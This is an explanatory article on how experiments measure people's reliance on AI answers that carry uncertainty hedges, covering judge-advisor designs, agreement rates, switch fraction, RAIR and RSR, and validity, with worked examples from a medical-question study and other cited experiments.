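# Measuring reliance and ecological validity in experiments on AI uncertainty communication

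## What do these experiments try to find out?

Experiments on AI uncertainty communication test whether people rely less on an AI's answer when the AI signals that the answer may be wrong. In a typical trial, a participant reads a yes-or-no medical question that few people could answer from memory. The screen also shows a reply from an AI search engine, which begins "I'm not sure, but it seems" and then gives an answer with links to sources. The participant can accept the answer, open the links or search elsewhere before submitting yes or no. Other participants get the same reply without the opening words, and the researchers compare what the two groups submit. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used trials of this kind in *I'm Not Sure, But*.

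The opening words are a hedge, also called an uncertainty expression, which means words, numbers or highlighting that an AI uses to signal that its answer may be wrong. Designers want hedges because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search, produce fluent and plausible text whether or not it is right. In 2023 a lawyer filed a court brief containing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Hedges can backfire, even though adding them seems an easy remedy. Kim and colleagues warn that an assistant that admits doubt may seem more trustworthy than it is, which would lead people to accept more of its mistakes. A hedge on a correct answer may also lead people to reject something they should have believed. Nobody can tell from a hedge's wording alone which effect it will have.

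Users can rely too much or too little on a model even when it is well calibrated, meaning that its expressed confidence matches how often its answers are right. Suppose an assistant opens 100 answers with the same hedge, which conveys roughly a 60% chance of being right, and 60 of them are right. One user ignores the hedge and accepts all 100 answers, including the 40 mistakes, while another discards all 100 and loses the 60 good ones.

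People can also respond differently to the same words depending on the context. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a trivia game. Participants saw a question and the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", without the answer. They chose either to rely on the agent or to look the answer up later. Relying on the agent gained points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong. Participants relied on a moderately confident phrase less often from an agent that usually sounded certain than from one that usually sounded unsure. They also relied about 10% more on replies to questions that involved calculation. Checking the model's calibration phrase by phrase would have missed both effects.

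### Reliance, trust and the two kinds of error

Reliance is what a person does with an AI's answer, such as adopting it or setting it aside. Trust is the person's attitude towards the AI, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Lee and See (2004) drew this distinction in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their model, which draws on social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance. Workload or a person's confidence in their own skill can also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

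A person can therefore trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but don't have time to engage it. People also rely on systems they don't trust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students about the help they seek with their studies. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." This one student is enough to show that people can rely on AI without trusting it, but eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the students described their habits without anyone observing them.

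Overreliance means accepting wrong answers from an AI, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Automation researchers called these failures misuse and disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after a faulty navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance more broadly, to include handing a task to an AI when the person would do better not to. The medical trial described above can hardly measure this kind of overreliance, because the experimenter has already decided that the AI will answer.

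*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance and found no agreed definition of it. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, under which people rely appropriately when they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Another ten used a stricter standard, which requires people to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. The two standards diverge when the AI is very accurate. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100, a user who accepts everything relies appropriately 95 times by the traditional standard, without exercising any judgement.

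This matters because a hedge can lower reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Suppose the 100 hedged answers from the earlier example, 60 right and 40 wrong, are all answers to yes-or-no questions. Without the hedge, people accept every answer and get 60 questions right. With it, they reject ten of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones, and still get 60 right. An experiment that recorded only how often people followed the AI would show a clear drop in reliance, even though people were no more accurate.

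### The judge-advisor design

Most of these experiments use the judge-advisor design, which psychologists devised to study advice between people. One person (the judge) receives advice and then makes the final decision. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the design in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* because existing research was of little help in understanding advice. Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that research on group decisions dealt mostly with equal partners, while research on individual decisions left out interaction with others. Neither covered someone who asks a doctor or lawyer for an opinion, since the advisor contributes but only the person asking decides.

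In the usual procedure, the judge forms an opinion, receives advice and then gives a final judgement, so the experimenter can see how much the judge's opinion changed. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed the results of such experiments in *Advice taking and decision-making*. According to Treffenstädt, one of the most robust results is that judges discount advice in favour of their own opinion, even when the advisor is an expert.

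In many of these studies, the judge saw computer-generated numbers or opinions collected in an earlier experiment, with no advisor present, so the format was easy to adapt to AI. AI researchers adopted it because the roles match, with the AI advising and the person remaining responsible, as *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) points out. The shared format also lets researchers compare human and AI advice directly. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), the source of the advice affected how likely participants were to use it at all, but those who used it gave human and AI advice much the same weight.

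The format has an old weakness. Sniezek and two co-authors complained in 2004 that an advisor who is not part of the experiment cannot react to the judge. The complaint applies with some force to chatbots, because a user who reads "I'm not sure" in a real conversation can ask why, but a participant who reads a prewritten reply on a survey page cannot.

Experimenters also have to choose when the advice appears. In a sequential design, participants answer, see the advice and then answer again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features the AI had highlighted, which showed whether they had read it. Afterwards they predicted and rated their confidence again. In a concurrent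 design, the advice is on the screen from the start and participants answer once, as in the medical trial. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the two designs human-first and AI-first. It notes that researchers report anchoring, in which people stay too close to the AI's recommendation, more often in AI-first designs.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and four a concurrent one, with some papers using both. These numbers probably overstate how common the sequential design is in the field, because the review included only experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require a first answer.

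When participants give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can see whether the advice changed it. Measures such as the switch fraction and the weight of advice depend on this first answer. It can also be used to set a benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares how well people perform with the best they could have achieved by combining their own prediction with the AI's.

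Asking participants for a first answer before they see the AI's may change the behaviour under study. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had participants estimate the calories in foods using other people's opinions. Participants who could not form their own estimate beforehand were less egocentric in their use of the opinions, and more accurate, than those who could. Likewise, a participant who has already committed to an answer may stick to it if the AI expresses even slight uncertainty. Showing the AI's answer from the start also better matches many real uses of an assistant, since people often ask because they have no answer yet. Kim and colleagues did not ask for a first answer because they did not expect participants to be able to answer the medical questions unaided.

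### Construct, internal and external validity

Even a carefully run experiment can mislead if its measure doesn't capture reliance, if something other than the hedge caused the difference between groups, or if the result doesn't hold outside the experiment. An experiment can have any one of these problems without the others, and solving one can make another worse.

Construct validity concerns the measure: does it capture the thing it is named after? Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments from 2019 on whether explaining an AI's workings raises trust. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, counted how often they followed the machine's prediction, and reported that explanations increased trust. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a questionnaire, and found that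 explanations made no difference. The findings look contradictory, but the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust. (The tasks differed as well, so the choice of measure may not be the whole explanation.)

The gap also appears within a single experiment. *Why not both?* (2023) tested displays of AI uncertainty. In trials where participants switched their prediction, their trust scores were 5.51% higher, while their reliance scores were 33.11% higher. The questionnaire alone would have shown very little change. Behavioural measures can also mislead, since a person who agrees with the AI may have already thought the same thing.

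Internal validity is the degree to which an experiment can show that the hedge itself caused a change in users' behavior. In ordinary use, an assistant may hedge mostly on hard questions, so if users reject hedged answers more often, the cause could be the hedge or the difficulty of the questions. Kim and colleagues ruled out difficulty as an explanation by choosing at random which answers carried a hedge. This also made the experiment somewhat less realistic, because a randomly placed hedge gives the participant no information about whether the answer is right, whereas a good assistant's hedge should.

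The trivia experiments by Zhou and colleagues provide strong evidence of cause for one result and weak evidence for another. In one experiment, each participant interacted with two agents that were identical except that one opened half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Participants relied on the greeting agent 1.68% more on average, and because the agents differed only in the greeting, there is good reason to think it caused the increase. The paper's more striking result, a 30% difference in reliance, comes from grouping participants by how competent they thought the agent was. These opinions were not randomly assigned, so people who were already inclined to rely on the agent may have rated it more highly afterwards.

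External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks, systems and settings. Ecological validity is how closely a study's task, setting, people and stakes resemble the situation it is meant to inform. Research on advice has low ecological validity. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies of advice between people, 81.8% of which used laboratory experiments. The typical participant cannot choose whether to receive advice, does not know the advisor and decides within minutes. Often the only thing at stake is a payment at the end.

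Such results can still be informative despite the artificial setting. Kämmer and colleagues report that managers and entrepreneurs seek more advice when they face greater uncertainty, and that laboratory participants seek more advice when a task is difficult, so the two effects run in the same direction. The pattern that *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* describes for human and AI advice also reappeared, in much the same form, in an experiment where dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a lesion. The participants and the task were quite different from the original ones, although the dermatologists were not making these decisions in a clinic.

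Findings from a realistic study may not apply in other settings. In field studies from the same review, chief executives in stable business environments tended to seek advice inside their companies, while rapid change led executives to look outside. A study of real executives making real decisions in a stable industry would have high ecological validity, but it would still give the wrong idea of where executives in a turbulent industry seek advice.

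An experiment's result carries over to everyday use only if the causes of the behaviour are present in both settings. Surface resemblance is only a rough guide to whether they are. For example, a student might turn to AI at two in the morning because nobody else is available. An experimenter could reproduce the student's coursework and the exact wording of the assistant's hedge, but if the session took place in the afternoon with the AI's answer already on the screen, it would leave out the student's reason for relying on the AI.

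## What does agreement with the AI measure?

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. Researchers need only the two answers to calculate it, so they can use it even when participants see the AI's answer from the start. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported it. The measure is probably more common in the wider field, because the review excluded studies that measured reliance only through agreement, switching or accuracy.

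A person's answer can match the AI's because they adopted it, already knew it, found it on the web or guessed. The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues can be used to estimate how often answers match without the AI's influence, because one group of participants never saw the AI.

### The medical-question experiment

Kim and colleagues gave 404 online participants eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the drug Ocella and whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. Participants could search the web, but the researchers chose questions that popular search engines did not answer directly.

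In July 2023, the researchers put the questions to a real search assistant, Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. They kept its replies almost word for word but attributed them to a fictional "AI system A". They picked the final eight questions so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four. The AI's answers were also split evenly between yes and no, so a participant who said yes to everything would have agreed with it half the time.

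The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups saw the AI's replies: one without hedges, one with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and one with impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". In both hedge groups, a random half of the replies contained a hedge. The fourth group saw no replies, and the researchers did not tell them that an AI was involved.

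| Group | People | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

For the no-AI group, "agreement" means how often people's answers matched AI replies they never saw. Reporting this figure was Kim and colleagues' only departure from their preregistered plan.

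People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less than people who saw no hedges, and they were significantly more accurate. People who saw impersonal hedges also agreed less and were more accurate than people who saw no hedges, but neither difference was significant. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment is weak evidence that one wording works better. People without the AI agreed with it significantly less than people who saw unhedged replies, and were significantly more accurate. The researchers did not test the no-AI group against the hedge groups, so the gap between 74.2% and 72.8% is weak evidence of a real difference.

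One hedged reply did not make the AI's answer clear, which affects what counts as agreement. Each unhedged reply began with "Yes" or "No", and the hedge replaced that word. The Ocella question was whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect, but without the opening word, the hedged reply was only that it seemed to be "a serious side effect". A participant who answered no did not contradict this reply, but the researchers counted the answer as disagreement. The other seven replies are clear without the opening word, so the problem probably explains only a small part of the fall in agreement.

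### How often people match an AI they never saw

People who never saw the AI's replies still gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time. The 80.9% agreement rate among people who saw unhedged replies therefore overstates how often the AI changed an answer.

On yes-or-no questions, someone who guessed would match the AI's answer half the time. Knowledge doesn't raise that figure when the AI is right on only half the questions. Someone with a 74.2% chance of being right on every question would match 74.2% of the AI's right answers and 25.8% of its wrong ones, which averages 50%. The no-AI group matched more often than this because they were right on 77.9% of the questions the AI answered correctly but only 64.7% of those it got wrong.

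Shared sources may explain some of the shared mistakes. The no-AI group reported searching the web for 92.9% of their answers, and Copilot also drew on web pages. One question asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration had approved spironolactone for acne. It had not, but doctors sometimes prescribe the drug for that purpose, so a person who read about this online could easily reach the same wrong answer as Copilot.

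*Beyond accuracy* (2020) compares the mistakes of people with those of image-recognition systems and notes that two accurate observers must agree on many trials by chance. For example, if a person and an AI are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, they will give the same answer on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even if the person never sees the AI's answers. That is higher than the overall agreement rate of any group in the medical experiment.

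Agreement also depends on the number of options. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians chose treatments with the help of an AI that recommended intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time, against a base rate of 33% without seeing its recommendation. Because the clinicians had more than two options, it is fairer to compare the increases over the two baselines than to compare this 42% with the 80.9% in the medical experiment. The increases were about 9 percentage points for the clinicians and 22.5 for the people who saw unhedged medical answers.

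Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups in the medical experiment would, on average, have matched the AI equally often without seeing its replies. Subtracting one group's rate from another's therefore cancels out the accidental matches. The 22.5-point difference estimates the effect of seeing unhedged replies, and the 6.1-point difference between 80.9% and 74.8% estimates the effect of adding first-person hedges.

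Economists who study persuasion rescale these differences to make them more useful. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) uses the example of a school curriculum that may change students' opinions. The change in the share of students who hold an opinion, divided by the share who did not already hold it, is the share of persuadable students whom the curriculum persuaded. The same change divided by the share who hold the opinion afterwards is the proportion of those students who hold it because of the curriculum.

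Both calculations can be done for the medical experiment. Without the AI, 41.6% of answers would have differed from the AI's. Seeing the unhedged replies changed about 54% of those answers (22.5 divided by 41.6). About 28% of the matches in the unhedged group depended on the AI (22.5 divided by 80.9), and the other 72% would have happened without it.

These figures assume that the AI's reply never pushes anyone away from its answer. Without that assumption, the 54% is only a lower bound, as *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) explains for the general case. A later experiment with 308 people gives some reason to doubt the assumption here. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report that 28 participants described giving a different answer from the AI's when it offered no explanation. Some of them may have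 kept their own opinion, but others may have reacted against the unexplained answer.

Subtracting the baseline also removes some real reliance. People who saw unhedged medical replies reported doing their own web search for only 19.1% of their answers, compared with 92.9% in the no-AI group. Many of them must have taken an answer from the AI that they would otherwise have found by searching. That is reliance, but the subtraction removes it because their answer would have been the same without the AI. So although raw agreement overstates reliance, the difference from the baseline can understate it.

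### Agreement on right and wrong answers

The overall agreement rate doesn't show whether people accepted the AI's right answers or its wrong ones. When there are two options and the AI is right half the time, simple arithmetic can separate them. Let R be the share of right AI answers that people match, and W the share of wrong ones. People are accurate when they match a right answer or reject a wrong one, so:

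- agreement = ½R + ½W
- accuracy = ½R + ½(1 − W)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives agreement − accuracy = W − ½, so W = agreement − accuracy + 0.5. For the group that saw no hedges, W is 0.809 − 0.639 + 0.5 = 0.67, or 67%. Adding the two lines gives R = agreement + accuracy − 0.5.

Kim and colleagues also analysed the two kinds of question separately, so readers can check the arithmetic. For the hedge groups, the table gives the average of their separate figures for hedged and unhedged replies.

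| Group | Wrong answers matched (arithmetic) | Wrong answers matched (separate analysis) | Right answers matched (arithmetic) | Right answers matched (separate analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34.2% | 35.3% | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| AI without hedges | 67.0% | 67.0% | 94.8% | 88.5% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 52.0% | 52.2% | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 59.7% | 59.6% | 95.5% | 89.0% |

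The arithmetic works very well for wrong answers and less well for right ones. The published percentages are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and between questions, so they don't have to average out exactly. Overall agreement and accuracy are both roughly two to four points higher than the separate analysis implies. These errors nearly cancel in the formula for wrong answers, which subtracts one figure from the other, but they add up in the formula for right answers.

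The shortcut is less useful for more accurate AIs. If the AI answers a share p of the questions correctly, the formula becomes W = ½ + (agreement − accuracy) ÷ (2(1 − p)). If the AI is right 90% of the time, a one-point error in the difference between agreement and accuracy shifts the estimate of W by five points. The formula also fails when there are more than two options, since a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

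In the medical experiment, first-person hedges cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52% without reducing the acceptance of right ones, so participants' accuracy rose. They still gave the AI's wrong answers much more often than the no-AI group, which gave them 35% of the time. Kim and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and it uses only four questions that the AI answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly, so the exact size of these differences could easily change with other questions.

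People can also agree with an AI less often without becoming more accurate. Within the impersonal-hedge group, participants agreed with 84.7% of unhedged replies and 70.9% of hedged ones, a significant difference. Their accuracy hardly changed, at 69.4% with unhedged replies and 70.3% with hedged ones. The hedges led them to reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 83.1%, and when it was wrong, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0%. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

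The same behaviour would do harm with a more accurate AI. If nine in ten of the AI's answers were right, and the hedges and people's reactions to them stayed the same, people's accuracy would fall by 11.7 points on the right answers and rise by 15.2 points on the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy would drop by about nine points.

Comparing hedged with unhedged replies within one group has a further weakness, because hedges may change how people treat the replies without them. In the first-person group, participants agreed with 73.4% of hedged replies and 79.5% of unhedged ones, not a significant difference. However, they accepted 56.4% of the wrong answers without a hedge, compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The first-person hedges may have made people warier of the AI in general. A comparison within the group would miss that effect, because greater wariness lowers agreement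 with both kinds of reply.

### Could people tell right answers from wrong ones?

People who saw unhedged medical replies accepted 88.5% of the right ones and 67.0% of the wrong ones. The no-AI group's answers also matched the right replies far more often than the wrong ones, so this gap doesn't by itself show that people could tell right replies from wrong ones.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation that takes this into account. The paper reanalyses data from several experiments, some of which compared people who received AI advice with a separate group who did not. For each question, it divides the change in people's answers by the largest possible change, then averages the results separately for right and wrong advice.

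In the pooled medical results, unhedged replies produced about the same share of the possible increase in agreement whether they were right or wrong. When the replies were right, agreement rose from 77.9% to 88.5%, which is 48% of the possible increase. When they were wrong, it rose from 35.3% to 67.0%, which is 49%. The gap in raw agreement between right and wrong replies therefore came almost entirely from what people would have answered anyway. With first-person hedges, the share for wrong replies drops to about 26%. These are rough calculations from model estimates, but they suggest that the hedges helped people in a way that the unhedged replies did not.

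The calculation becomes less reliable when few people answer each question. In one of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, only five people without AI advice judged each hotel review, so one person could move the baseline by 20 percentage points. The researchers also counted any movement away from the AI's answer as zero. Some of that movement will be chance, and setting it to zero while keeping chance movement towards the AI can make people seem more receptive than they were.

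The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that agreement can be misleading without a no-AI group. Participants answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, and the researchers prepared a right and a wrong reply to every question. This avoids a weakness of the medical experiment, where the AI was right on some questions and wrong on others. When Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong (78.2%) than when it was right (67.2%).

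This does not mean that people prefer wrong answers. Kim and colleagues deliberately selected questions that fewer than half of a pilot sample answered correctly, so a wrong reply usually matched what people already believed. Suppose that 40% of participants would have been right on their own. Without seeing Theta's replies, their answers would have matched 40% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Both observed rates are about 45% of the way from those baselines to 100%, so Theta would have been equally persuasive when right and when wrong. The 40% is hypothetical, because the experiment had no group that answered without Theta.

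Splitting the results by correctness was still useful in this experiment because it revealed an effect that overall agreement would have hidden. Adding links to sources changed overall agreement only slightly, from 72.7% with bare answers to 70.8%. But agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%, while agreement with wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

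A design can also raise agreement with the AI without helping people judge its answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that combined predictions from different types of input, and showed participants the separate predictions behind its advice. When these predictions agreed, participants followed the advice more often and caught fewer of its mistakes. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the predictions agreed, so their agreement gave no information about whether the advice was correct. The paper notes that following such advice more often can still improve results if the AI is more accurate than the person.

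### Why not ask for a first answer?

If participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's, researchers would know directly whether they had already agreed with it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Under this definition, cases where the two answers match provide no information about reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also says that researchers cannot infer reliance from such cases.

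Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not capture reliance directly, and that asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's reply allows more direct measures. They did not ask for a first answer because they expected few participants to know the answers. Many first answers would have been guesses, and a person who gives up a guess after reading the AI's reply may be acting sensibly.

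The no-AI group's 74.2% accuracy shows that people could often answer the questions by searching the web. The researchers could therefore have asked participants for a first answer after a search, but participants would then have seen the AI's reply only after doing most of the work themselves. The instructions described a different situation, asking participants to imagine that they had asked an AI a question they couldn't answer and had just received the reply. Using a separate no-AI group preserved that situation and still provided a baseline, although it could not show which participants had changed their minds.

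## What does recording a first answer add?

Recording a first answer before the AI's reply appears lets researchers see who changed their mind and whether the change helped. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this matters ethically as well as statistically. AI advice harms a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis because of it, but not one who would have missed the disease anyway.

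### Eight possible outcomes

The first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Suppose a person answers 100 two-option questions, sees an AI's answer to each and then answers again. The person's first answer and the AI's answer are both right on 45 questions, only the AI's is right on 25, only the person's on 15, and neither on 15. The person then switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the 25 questions that only the AI had right, and on 6 of the 15 that only the person had right. The person keeps every answer that already matches the AI's.

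Raees and Papangelis show how three views of appropriate reliance label the eight combinations. The table adds the number of questions in the example.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Questions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Overreliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
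| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
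| Right | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view leaves out the first answer. It counts 69 of the 100 outcomes as appropriate, but in 45 of these the person's first answer was already right and the AI agreed with it. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, includes only the 40 questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

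Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced the dominance view in 2023. It keeps all eight combinations so that researchers can judge whether the AI's influence did good or harm. Its term "over-reliance" can confuse readers because it means giving up one's own answer for the AI's, which is beneficial when the AI is right. Only two of the 22 experiments in the review use this view.

### One set of answers, seven results

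The same 100 questions produce very different figures depending on the measure. The last column shows how many of the 22 experiments reported each measure.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all questions | 69 ÷ 100 = 69% | 16 |
| Agreement rate | final answers matching the AI's ÷ all questions | 81 ÷ 100 = 81% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | changes to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from it | 21 ÷ 40 = 52.5% | 8 |
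| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice | 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60 | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice | 9 ÷ 15 = 0.60 | 9 |
| Overreliance | wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers | 21 ÷ 30 = 70% | 13 |
| Underreliance | right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers | 10 ÷ 70 = 14% | 8 |

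The review left out experiments that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, so these counts make RAIR and RSR look more common than they are. For example, the 22 don't include the medical-question experiment by Kim and colleagues.

The person's final accuracy of 69% is better than the 60% they would have scored alone, but slightly worse than the AI's 70%, which they would have matched by accepting all its answers. Schemmer and colleagues say that people achieve appropriate reliance only when they do better with the AI than either they or the AI would alone, so this person does not meet that standard. Final accuracy can't show why, because accepting bad advice and refusing good advice both lower it.

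The 70% overreliance figure overstates how often the AI led the person into mistakes, because they had already made 15 of the 21 mistakes counted as accepting a wrong answer. Underreliance looks low, at 14%, because the person already had 45 of the AI's 70 right answers. On the 25 questions where the AI could have corrected them, they rejected its answer ten times, or 40% of the time.

Researchers also use different denominators under the same name, so readers have to check the formulas before comparing two experiments. The overreliance formula in the review's appendix divides the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. In the example, that is 6 out of 40, or 15%. Dividing the same six mistakes by the 15 right first answers at risk gives 40%. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) defines switch fraction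 as a share of initial disagreements, which gives 52.5%, but also uses the name for a measure that divides by all recommendations, which gives 21%.

Switch fraction also counts good and bad changes equally. A second person with the same first answers might adopt only 6 of the AI's 25 helpful answers and all 15 of its harmful ones. This person would also switch 21 times, giving the same switch fraction of 52.5%, but their final accuracy would be 51%, compared with 69% for the first person. Campagner and colleagues distinguish such cases with dominance orientation, which is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes. The first person scores 0.43 and the second −0.43.

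Recording a first answer also makes a large difference to measured reliance in real data. Campagner and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic tasks. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but their influence index, which subtracts agreement before the advice from agreement after it, never exceeded 0.27. In the MRI task, the odds that a clinician would keep a wrong answer against correct advice were about seven times the odds of correcting it, which the researchers could not have found from final answers alone.

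### Reading RAIR and RSR together

Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone. Someone who always adopts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never does has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Berger and colleagues describe this problem with a model from signal detection theory, which separates a person's general tendency to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. A hedge that only makes people more reluctant to accept advice will raise RSR and lower RAIR. A hedge that also helps them judge the advice can raise one measure without lowering the other.

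The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why this matters. They asked 200 online participants to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. (The highlighting explained the prediction and did not express doubt.)

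| | Prediction only | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

In Schemmer and colleagues' prediction-only group, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right (the RAIR) and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. The similar rates suggest that the group's high RSR reflects a reluctance to switch, rather than an ability to recognise wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues interpret it. With highlighted words, the two rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, so those participants may have been somewhat better at judging the advice, though the rise in RAIR was only just significant (p = 0.05).

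Recording first answers also gave the researchers a more sensitive test of accuracy. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the change from first to final answer did. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points in the group shown only the prediction and rose by 2.5 points in the group shown highlighting. Part of that gap comes from the highlighting group's lower starting accuracy, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of highlighting.

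A higher RSR can come with lower accuracy. The person in the worked example adopts 60% of the AI's helpful answers and 40% of its harmful ones, which shows some ability to tell them apart. But the AI is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements, so this person should lean towards accepting its advice. In the standard version of the signal detection model, someone with the same ability and the best possible willingness to accept advice would get nearly 71 questions right. A hedge that made the person more cautious about all advice would raise RSR and lower accuracy.

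Both measures also use less data than the agreement rate, as Campagner and colleagues point out. In the example, RSR is calculated from only 15 of the 100 questions. If those questions were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 25 percentage points, compared with about 8 for agreement. An experiment therefore needs many participants or questions to show that a hedge changed RSR.

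### When the person and the AI already agree

RAIR, RSR and switch fraction leave out every question on which the person's first answer matched the AI's. If the person keeps that answer, there is no reliance to observe. Schemmer and colleagues argue that a person who abandons it has followed neither the AI nor their own first judgement, so it is doubtful whether "reliance" describes what happened.

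These are good reasons to keep such cases out of a reliance score, but the omission hides effects that matter in research on hedging. Suppose a hedge makes the person in the example doubt themselves and abandon 5 of the 45 right answers they shared with the AI. Final accuracy falls from 69% to 64%, but RAIR, RSR and switch fraction stay the same. They would also stay the same if the hedge led the person to reconsider and abandon 5 of the 15 shared mistakes, even though accuracy would rise to 74%, which is better than the AI alone.

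Confirmation is even harder to detect. A person who is unsure of an answer may stop checking once the AI gives the same one, but might have searched again if the AI had hedged. The final answer may be the same either way, so researchers need to record something besides answers, such as confidence before and after the advice or whether the person looks for more information.

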